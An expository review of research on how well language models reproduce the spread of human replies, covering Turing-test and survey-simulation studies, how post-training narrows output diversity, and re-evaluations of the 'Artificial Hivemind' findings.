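People can mistake newer models for humans in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. When the prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent without that persona. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 with the persona 56 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance, and the old chatbot ELIZA 23 per cent of the time.

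This is good evidence that a model can keep giving replies that a person might plausibly give throughout a five-minute conversation. The gap between 73 and 36 per cent also shows that a model's default replies can be less humanlike than those it can give on request.

But a program can pass as a person without matching the range of replies a population gives. If its conversations were distributed exactly as people's are, judges could only guess and would pick it half of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times as often as the reverse, so its conversations must have differed from the real ones in some way the judges noticed. Presumably the shy young person it played was closer to their idea of a human being than many actual humans. Even a score of exactly 50 per cent wouldn't establish a match, because a program could pass with every judge by playing one convincing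 character who answers all news of a lost job in the same slang.

Researchers who test assistants often use a second model to play the user, so they need models that can play more than the assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants play users poorly, and that better assistants were worse at it. Real users are vague and often reveal what they want bit by bit. When the researchers instead trained a model on the user's side of conversations and had it bring coding and mathematics problems to GPT-4o, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent. The fall alone doesn't prove that the simulated users were realistic, since gibberish would also lower the score, but the trained model also came closer to human users in direct comparisons. A model's ability to write like ordinary people appears to depend a good deal on what developers train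 it to do.

### Simulating a population

The broadest test of whether models match populations is a collection of 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, turned surveys, moral dilemmas, gambling choices and personality tests into multiple-choice questions, and tested 45 models on how well they predicted the shares of people choosing each option. The score for a question is

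*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*))

where *P* is the human distribution, *Q* the model's, and *U* gives every option the same probability. A perfect match scores 100, and spreading the probability evenly scores 0. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average of TVD(*P*, *U*) over a whole dataset, but the simpler version is enough for the friend's message:

| Model's probabilities (sympathy, question, advice, joke) | Distance from people | Score |
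|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.68, 0.25, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.18 | 40 |
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15, 0 | 0.05 | 83 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | −67 |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, about the same as the second row. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, most models scored below 20, and ten scored lower than an even spread would. These models are from early 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

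The third row in the table shows a lasting limit of the score. A model that never jokes can score 83, because jokes are only 5 per cent of the replies. Even a high score is therefore weak evidence that a model matches people's rare replies.

The scores also measure something slightly different for assistants and base models. Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities directly, but asked assistants to state percentages, because assistants did much better that way. An assistant can therefore score well by knowing facts about a population, even if its own replies don't vary as that population's do.

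The best models did well on ordinary opinion questions, worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices, and often worse than predicting an even spread of answers on conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and how funny people found a joke. They also lost accuracy when the prompt specified a group, by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. These figures probably overstate the usual loss, because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most.

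Larger models did better in these tests, so part of the problem may go away. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 small models trained with different amounts of computation. As computation increased, prediction error fell steadily on the World Values Survey, on psychological experiments, and on a study that followed Americans over decades. After examining 35 larger base models, they expect rapid improvement on most opinion and behaviour questions, especially for populations that English web text covers well. Predictions of under-represented groups' opinions improve more slowly. Larger models were hardly better at matching human habits such as avoiding risk, even after training on the tasks. Both this study and SimBench leave open-ended replies for later research.

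A simulation can also look impressive because the answers are easy to guess from simple facts about the respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with a method that looks up answers by demographic group, using an American attitude survey and a values survey covering 63 countries. The models had no advantage over that method in predicting individuals. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports an overall quality score of 0.81 for its best model, 0.82 for a statistical formula fitted to other respondents, and 0.89 for the same people's real answers. It also found that the models' answers covered too narrow a range and were too consistent from one question to the next.

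These comparisons are a little unfair to the models, because the statistical formula needs other people's answers to the survey, while a language model can attempt a question that nobody has asked before. Still, the comparisons weaken the idea that a model has a special understanding of how individual people differ.

### Rare answers and particular groups

The most direct evidence on rare answers comes from *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. Researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, answer nearly 300 questions as a "digital twin" of each of several thousand survey panellists, who had answered the same questions at about the same time. The three surveys they copied had samples of 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). The share choosing an answer differed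 between the twins and the panellists by 12 percentage points on average.

On many questions, some answers vanished. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives the share of questions on which at least one option attracted few or no takers:

| Least popular option chosen by | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 47% |
| Under 1% of respondents | 1% | 66% |
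| Under 5% of respondents | 27% | 77% |

Neither avoiding offensive opinions nor preferring middling answers explains all the differences between the twins and American adults. Avoiding offence may explain why no twin wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, a view held by 11 per cent of adults. It doesn't explain why no twin reported sleeping four hours or less a night, as 5 per cent of adults do, or why 1 per cent of the twins reported having visited ten or more countries, compared with 13 per cent of adults. A preference for middling answers doesn't explain why 98 per cent of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, a view that 42 per cent of Americans hold.

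Differences within groups shrank too. Among the twins of Hispanic adults, 97 per cent were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, against a true figure of 43 per cent. Among the twins of Democrats and people who lean that way, 86 per cent thought billionaires were bad for the country, against a true figure of 45 per cent. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes this as exaggerating the differences between groups. The model had learned something true about each group and applied it to nearly all of the group's members.

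The errors were also larger for some groups than for others, averaging 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, and 15.1 for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults. In a smaller test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulated a public with more extreme views than the real one, whereas Opus simulated a more moderate one, so these distortions depend partly on which model is used.

It is still reasonable to think that models cover the range of replies, because the missing answers don't show that Opus is unable to give them. A prompt that described someone who sleeps four hours a night would surely get the answer "four hours". Each twin gives only one reply, and if that is always the likeliest one, rare answers disappear even when the model's probabilities are right. Pew Research Center designed the twins to answer independently, so that two people with similar profiles could differ, but this doesn't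 stop all of them from choosing the likeliest answer.

This answer is enough to defend the claim that a model *can* produce a rare reply when asked for one, but not the claim that its replies, taken together, cover the range that people give. Surveys are also an easy case, since every rare answer is already on the list of options. A model replying to "I didn't get the job" has no such list, so it would have to generate the joke itself.

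## How training as an assistant narrows the range of replies

When Claude answered surveys in place of thousands of Americans, many rare answers disappeared, although it could surely have given most of them on request. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, because it rewards some replies over others. If post-training makes the joke about the lost job rarer, the assistant may have lost the ability to joke, or it may now joke only when asked.

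### What reward training aims for

In reward training, the network writes replies, a scoring program gives each one a number called its reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded replies more probable. The scoring program is often a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Training for reward alone can ruin the text, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For simplicity, we assume here that this is the base model.

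Let *p*ᵢ be the base model's probability for reply *i*, *q*ᵢ the new model's probability and *r*ᵢ the reward. The aim is to make this as large as possible:

Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − (1/β) Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. A larger β means a weaker penalty. (Some papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is 1/β here.) The best probabilities are

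*q*\*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(β*r*ᵢ) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ *p*ⱼ exp(β*r*ⱼ)

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r*ᵢ = (1/β)[ln(*q*\*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) + ln *Z*]. Substituting this into the objective makes *p*ᵢ cancel and leaves

(1/β) ln *Z* − (1/β) Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *q*\*ᵢ)

The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The sum in the second term is zero when *q* equals *q*\* and positive otherwise, for the same reason that a model's cross-entropy is lowest when it matches people exactly. The objective is therefore highest at *q*\*.

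Suppose a base model's replies to the friend's message are distributed the same way as the hundred people's, and the scoring program gives sympathetic replies a reward of 1.0 and all other replies 0.8.

| Kind of reply | Base model | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Question | 30% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| Advice | 15% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Joke | 5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The other replies don't disappear, because dropping them would raise the penalty by more than the reward. At β = 10, a model that always sympathised would receive the full reward of 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.069, for a total of 0.931. The mixture in the table scores 0.943.

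A reward gap of 0.2 is small. Developers often turn preferences into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the difference in reward. When *d* is 0.2, raters prefer sympathy to a question 55 times in 100, yet the trained model sympathises 88 or 98 times in 100. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model.

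### Possible, but never seen

The formula multiplies each base probability by a positive number, so any reply that was possible before training is still possible afterward. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) include such a penalty in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, partly to avoid mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on one or a few replies. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training with this penalty often leads to collapse even when the training works perfectly.

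These claims are compatible because a reply such as a joke can remain possible but be so unlikely that no user will ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common weight for the penalty, which corresponds to β = 1,000. At that weight, if two replies start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If sympathy and jokes both instead earn the same reward of 1.0, the exponentials cancel, and sympathy stays ten times as likely as a joke whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a defect because they want every good reply to be common. It is an advantage for someone who wants a model to match how often people give each kind of reply, provided the base model had those proportions right.

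Their own experiment suggests that real training doesn't always follow the formula. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not have changed. But in all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up outputting only one of the numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the base model already favoured. A very strong preference for 1 in the base model could explain the runs that ended in 1, but not any that ended in 2.

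Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, offer an explanation based on chance. An ideal update preserves the proportions among equally rewarded replies, but a real update uses a limited sample, which can shift them. Suppose two replies each have a probability of 0.5, and an update is equally likely to produce 60/40 or 40/60. The average is still 50/50, but entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. The next update starts from these uneven probabilities. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, expected entropy falls with each such update, although a particular update can still raise entropy. This holds even if the procedure penalizes every sampled reply instead of rewarding it.

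Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a bias that would remain even without noise. In their analysis, training pushes each reply by its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model offers sympathy with probability 0.5 and asks questions with probability 0.3. If both get a reward of 1 while advice and jokes get 0, the average is 0.8 and both good kinds of reply have an advantage of 0.2. Sympathy gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and questions get 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so training favors sympathy even though the rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that the penalty only opposes it. In this example, however, the push weakens as the bad replies disappear, because the average approaches 1. How far a model collapses in practice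 therefore depends on how long developers train it.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

So far the rewards have been made-up numbers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that real rewards favour common replies because human raters do. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to believe it more readily. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias, and model it as

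*r*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + α ln *p*ᵢ

where *u*ᵢ is how good the reply really is and α is the strength of the bias. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters still tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Correctness isn't everything that makes an answer helpful, so some of this may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

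If the biased reward goes into the formula for the optimum, the base probability appears with a new exponent:

*q*\*ᵢ ∝ *p*ᵢ^(1 + αβ) exp(β*u*ᵢ)

When all the replies are equally good, the last factor cancels and the exponent alone determines the result. With α = 0.1 and β = 10, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5 and raises the probability of a sympathetic reply from 50 to 68 per cent. Zhang and colleagues measured a much larger bias, 0.57, but they estimated it from the average probability per token, so it can't be inserted directly into a formula about whole replies.

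Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that tends to give the most typical answer will then give the most typical list, and that a typical list is varied. When asked to name a US state, models repeatedly gave California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead gave a probability for each state, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

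They also scored how much poems by a model called Tulu differed in meaning at different stages of post-training. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after training on example answers and 10.8 per cent after training on preferences. Verbalized Sampling kept it at around 30 per cent, or two thirds of the base model's score.

It is less clear how much the probabilities contribute. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for ordinary prompts, 2.93 for prompts that simply requested several jokes, and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. Nearly all of the gain for jokes therefore came from asking for a list. The probabilities helped more with stories, where the three ratings were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. When a model writes a list, the earlier items are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. This makes the list varied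 but doesn't make it representative. Ilia and Aziz found that asking ChatGPT for forty next words in one prompt moved its predictions further from those of human readers.

Still, the Tulu result is good evidence that much of the variety missing from an assistant's usual replies remains available.

### Which stage and which data

The reward formula suggests that variety should disappear during reward training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked this with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the training data and intermediate versions. They compared 13 models of the same size on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and drew 16 outputs per prompt. They used four measures of diversity, covering wording, meaning, logical disagreement and the effective number of different outputs.

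The models come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. The Think line first trained on about 2.3 million worked examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct line continued from that point with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without step-by-step reasoning. Both lines then trained on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. The RL-Zero line had only reward training. The table shows how much diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

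| Line | Example answers | Preferences | Reward training | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of range came from imitating example answers, before any rewards were involved. The network learns to match the examples, much as a base model learns to match its training text, so it gives a narrow range of replies if the examples are narrow. Two teachers who always answer in similar ways would teach similar answers. The formula is more relevant to the preference stage, which used direct preference optimisation. This method has the same optimum as reward training with a penalty but skips the separate scoring program.

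The final reward stage of the Think and Instruct lines had no penalty, yet it changed their overall diversity by only about 5 points. On these tasks, at least, the models were far from the collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable. Collapse was closer on school mathematics problems, where reward training removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data determines the collapse in diversity, but their evidence better supports a weaker claim they make elsewhere in the paper, that the two vary together. The Instruct line started from a model that had already collapsed, then recovered some diversity, so its 38 per cent loss combines the earlier collapse with the partial recovery. The training examples differed in format as well as in the number of teachers. The researchers also ran every model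 at a temperature of 0.6, and the base model's replies would probably have been more varied at the 1.0 its developers recommend.

The remaining variety is often in wording rather than meaning. The models used at least as wide a range of words and phrases as before, but to say much the same things. In stories, the Think line's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, the line lost 78 per cent of its diversity of meaning. Someone who read only a few replies to the friend could easily mistake different wordings of sympathy for a wide range of responses.

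Making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning didn't restore the variety of their replies. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the collapse is in the network itself, and conclude that changing how the models are used can't fix it alone. Their inference is sound as far as the reasoning format is concerned, but their conclusion is too broad, because Zhang and colleagues recovered much of Tulu's variety with a different prompt.

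### Training toward one side

When a user asks for variety, the model chooses which replies to give, but users often want a particular perspective. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model toward one perspective makes it worse at taking the opposite one on request.

Dierking and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions along which the psychologist Geert Hofstede compared cultures. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism, and each question on it offers a collectivist action and an individualist one. Both actions are reasonable, so neither answer is a mistake. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, for twelve runs per model. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on example answers, and also used preference training on GPT-4.1 mini and reward training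 on Llama-3.1. They held out all the questions about work and family and a third of the rest to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

At intervals during training, they gave each model three tests:

- In the default test, the model answered a question with no hint about which side to take.
- In the steering test, the prompt described one side, such as putting individual autonomy first, and told the model to answer accordingly even if it would otherwise recommend something else.
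- In the recognition test, the prompt gave the same description but only asked which of the two answers expressed it.

To pass the steering or recognition test on a question, a model had to get it right for both sides.

The default changed first. Models trained on example answers chose the favoured side on nearly every new question after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. It occurred at both ends of all six dimensions, even where the model had leaned the other way before training. It also extended to questions about work and family and to answers in the model's own words.

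Steerability, the ability to take a specified perspective faithfully when told to, declined during training. The models were highly steerable at first, but they increasingly chose the favoured answer whichever side the prompt requested. With preference and reward training, steerability declined more when the penalty was weaker. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words, and for a while some could still argue for a side that they no longer picked from the two options.

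### Lost ability or changed habit

A model may fail the steering test because it can't identify the answer that fits the request, or because it can but doesn't give that answer. Dierking and colleagues count a failure as "won't" if the model passes the recognition test on the same question and as "can't" if it doesn't, and most failures were "can't". Recognition often fell at about the same rate as steerability, and models that failed to recognise the right answers rarely followed the instructions.

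The final Llama-3.1 models scored near zero on both tests. The researchers then trained them on recognition questions with the correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, the models scored above 90 per cent on new questions for both recognition and steerability, while largely keeping their trained default.

In this final result, the repaired models still favoured one side by default but took the other on request, so a narrow default is not evidence that a model has lost the ability to reply differently. For example, an assistant that never jokes about a lost job may still be able to do so when asked.

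The "can't" failures are harder to interpret. The models' quick recovery on new questions suggests that their skill had weakened rather than disappeared, as it would for a person who recovered a skill after a few minutes' practice. But the prompts for recognition and steering had similar wording, so practice at one may have helped directly with the other. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability.

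The recognition test may also exaggerate the loss. It used the same kind of two-option question as the training, in which the favoured side had always been the right answer. A model with a strong enough habit of picking that side would pick it whatever the prompt asked, and so fail the test even if it still understood the difference between collectivism and individualism. Some models could still argue for the other side in their own words, so at least some of the "can't" failures may come from a habit too strong for an ordinary instruction to override.

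The distinction makes little difference to a user, who doesn't get the answer she asked for either way. It matters more to the claim that a model knows how to converse. A habit can block an ability without removing it, but we would hardly say that someone already knows how to comfort a friend if they could do it only after retraining.

The experiment deliberately exaggerates what happens to commercial assistants. Dierking and colleagues trained each model toward a single side to be sure what caused the change, whereas developers combine many aims. GPT-4.5, for example, was steerable enough that judges took it for the human far more often when it was given a persona. The results show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but they don't provide an estimate of how much steerability current assistants have lost.

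### Training for more than one reply

Developers can also change the training itself. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to the reward of every reply above a quality threshold, with a larger bonus for rarer replies. At β = 10, if all four kinds of reply to the friend are good enough, a joke gets an extra 0.1 × ln(0.50/0.05), or 0.23. This exactly offsets its lower starting probability, so each kind ends up at 25 per cent. In a test on creative questions with a small model, the better version of the method averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for a standard method and 4.01 before training. It also scored higher than the standard method on a separate measure of quality, but on one measure of variety in meaning it still scored below the model before training.

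Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the reply occurs, so that a reply's final probability is proportional to its reward. With a reward of 1.0 for sympathy and 0.8 for each of the other replies, sympathy would end up at 29 per cent and the others at about 24 per cent each. This suits a chemist looking for many promising molecules but not the friend, who would have about a one in four chance of getting a joke, when only one person in twenty would send one. Both methods spread probability over good replies without trying to match how often people give them.

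Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which lets the developer choose the mix of perspectives in a model's replies. It adds a second penalty to reward training, equal to (1/η) times the KL divergence between the model's mix and the target mix. A smaller η keeps the model closer to the target. This penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, training still favours the best-rewarded replies.

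If the four kinds of reply stand in for perspectives, the hundred people's shares can serve as the target. As β grows without limit, the probability of each kind approaches a value proportional to its target share times exp(η*r*), where *r* is the highest reward available for that kind. With η = 5 and the rewards used earlier, sympathy never rises above 73 per cent and jokes never fall below 2.7 per cent, however large β becomes. Without the second penalty, the probability of a joke would approach zero as β grew.

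One language model selects the prompts that call for several perspectives, and another rates where each answer falls between two opposing sides. Dierking and colleagues tried this method on a small Llama model in two settings. In both, the model moved firmly toward the rewarded side of one cultural dimension, while its answers on a second dimension came closer to the target mix. They describe the evaluation as preliminary and have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

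With this method, the model earns less reward whenever the target includes perspectives that score lower. Developers also have to pay for the judging and trust the judges, and someone has to choose the target. To save computation, the method compares the target with the mix of perspectives across all relevant prompts together. A model could therefore match the target by always taking one side on questions about work and the other on questions about family, so a user who asks about work would never get the second view.

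### Why developers want some narrowing

Dierking and colleagues point out that post-training is meant to narrow what a model does so that it reliably behaves well. They also don't object to defaults in themselves. An assistant may suggest a recipe with meat to someone who hasn't mentioned her diet, as long as it stops suggesting meat when she says she is vegan.

Some of the variety in a base model is also error. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on one set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56 per cent of its attempts and the final Think model in 93 per cent. Both nearly always got at least one of sixteen attempts right, so training mainly made the model more reliable. On a set of programming tasks, 62 per cent of the diversity lost in training came from removing wrong answers. But on a test of following detailed instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained among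 correct answers, so there training mostly removed acceptable alternatives.

Narrower output can also be better on tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing stories. A language model acting as judge preferred the Think and Instruct lines' stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, although those stories varied far less. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of their comparisons. A narrow model is better for a reader who wants one good story, but might not be for an editor putting together a collection of a hundred.

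In the friend's case, narrowing would remove "Did you prepare at all?", and few people would object. But reward training makes low-scoring replies less likely, and a kind joke that most raters find slightly risky can score as badly as a mild insult. Steerability helps somewhat, since Bob can tell the assistant that his friend likes to laugh at bad news. But he has to think of that himself, and people may ask an assistant what to write because they have no ideas.

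## Diversity: what is being counted, and against what

Asking one assistant five times for message ideas shows how much that model's replies vary. Asking five different assistants shows how much models differ from each other, and asking five friends shows how much people do. Bob's own replies to the message about the job would probably vary too if he could read it for the first time on five different mornings. But he would remember having answered it, so nobody can measure his variation by asking him repeatedly, as they can with a model.

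A group's replies can vary even if each member always replies in the same way. If one model always sympathises and another always asks a question, a user who tries both gets two kinds of reply. The hundred people who answered the friend each sent one message, so we can see only how replies vary between people.

A single reply can contain variety as well. One creativity test asks people to name ten words that are as different from each other as possible. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models scored well into the 90th percentile of human scores on this test. A model could score that high by giving the same ten words every time, so the paper measures repetition across replies separately.

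Researchers also have to decide whether a new wording of the same idea counts as a difference. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two replies as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

### Counting kinds and measuring similarity

If we can sort replies into kinds, we can calculate the effective number of kinds:

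*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The sum with its minus sign is the entropy of the distribution. *N*, the effective number of kinds, is 4 when four kinds are equally common, and falls towards 1 as one kind's share approaches 100 per cent. The hundred people's replies have an entropy of 1.14 nats, so *N* is 3.1, which means they are about as varied as replies split equally among three kinds. Reward training at β = 10, which raised sympathy's share to 88 per cent, cuts the entropy to 0.47 nats and *N* to 1.6.

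Counting the kinds of reply in a large sample would miss most of this change, because a thousand replies would almost certainly include all four kinds before and after training. Ten replies would include 3.2 kinds on average before training and 1.9 after, so these counts are comparable only when the samples are the same size.

Mean pairwise similarity doesn't need a list of kinds. It uses the angle between the lists of numbers, or embeddings, that represent the meanings of two replies. The cosine of this angle is 1 if the lists point the same way and near 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. For *n* replies with embeddings *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the average over all pairs is

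(2 / *n*(*n* − 1)) Σ cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*

Suppose that two replies to the friend have a similarity of 0.9 if they are of the same kind and 0.7 if they aren't. Two of the people's replies, drawn at random, are of the same kind 36.5 per cent of the time, so their average similarity is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.365, or 0.77. After reward training, two of the model's replies are of the same kind 78 per cent of the time, and their average similarity is 0.86. The effective number has halved, but the average similarity has risen by less than 0.1, because even replies of different kinds have a similarity of 0.7.

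### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this second measure on a large scale. It introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and had each of 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times. The models sampled at temperature 1 and drew each token only from the most likely ones that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, a common setting called top-p. If we applied the same limit to whole kinds of reply to the friend, the joke would never appear, so this setting probably removes some rare replies.

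In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family answered a request for a motto with the same words: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models in the same family may well share training data, so it is more surprising that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

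The best-known example is a request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the replies of all 25 models in two dimensions and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In one version of the paper they write that the replies form "just two primary clusters", while in another they more cautiously describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection".

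### What survives the re-evaluation

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, again 50 times each. Another language model, Claude Fable 5, then recorded what each reply compared time to.

A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 replies, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 and a weaver in 13.6, and there were many rarer comparisons. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies offered several metaphors. In replies from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with Schaeffer and colleagues, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent, and weaving wasn't the second most common idea. The claim of two clusters is therefore wrong. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that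 Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

But one cluster and a tail is hardly more reassuring than two clusters. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all the replies, but much of that came from 132 replies that offered several metaphors, mostly from five of the models. Among the 617 replies that settled on one metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river, and the effective number was 1.9. The tail shows that models can produce alternatives, which matters to someone who asks for a list, but someone who asks for one metaphor will usually get the river.

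Schaeffer and colleagues' broader criticism is that two replies can pass the similarity threshold of 0.8 while expressing different ideas. Sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, whatever ideas they contain, so 0.8 is less extreme for them than it looks beside the similarity of about 0.11 between replies to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified these pairs by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a model label the ideas. The median similarity was 0.72 with one method and 0.70 with the other, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs passed 0.8.

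Some of the original effect remains. Even when Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2 per cent of their same-request pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The river's dominance also remains, since it doesn't depend on embeddings.

Another of the original measurements is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 replies to a request and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct style. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that they would come from about 22 models if similarity did not depend on which model wrote each reply. Nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 people.

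The lack of human replies is the most serious gap in both studies. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a hundred people might often choose that metaphor too. Since all the different-idea pairs came from models, a writing style that models share could have raised the similarity within those pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

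They also tried a different prompt, telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This more than tripled one measure of spread, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary, from 13.8 to 44.8. The most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the replies that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which may be chance, and the labelling model could classify far fewer of the new replies. The prompt clearly made the text more varied and reduced the share of the most common idea, but it is less clear that it produced more ideas. Like the gains from Verbalized Sampling, this result counts against the view that only retraining can make replies more varied.

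### People answering the same prompts

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, provide part of the missing comparison. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection of conversations, where about three volunteers had answered each prompt. They then had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

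| Two answers to the same prompt, from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where each answer has a different source and the gap is 0.093. The top row compares one source with several, which Davey and colleagues defend on the grounds that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. That is a good reason to worry about how one popular assistant affects what a whole society reads. But the comparison doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than Bob would, because nobody asked the volunteers twice.

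The human figure of 0.657 is also lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues measured for model replies with different ideas. The prompts and languages differ, so this is only weak evidence that models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike.

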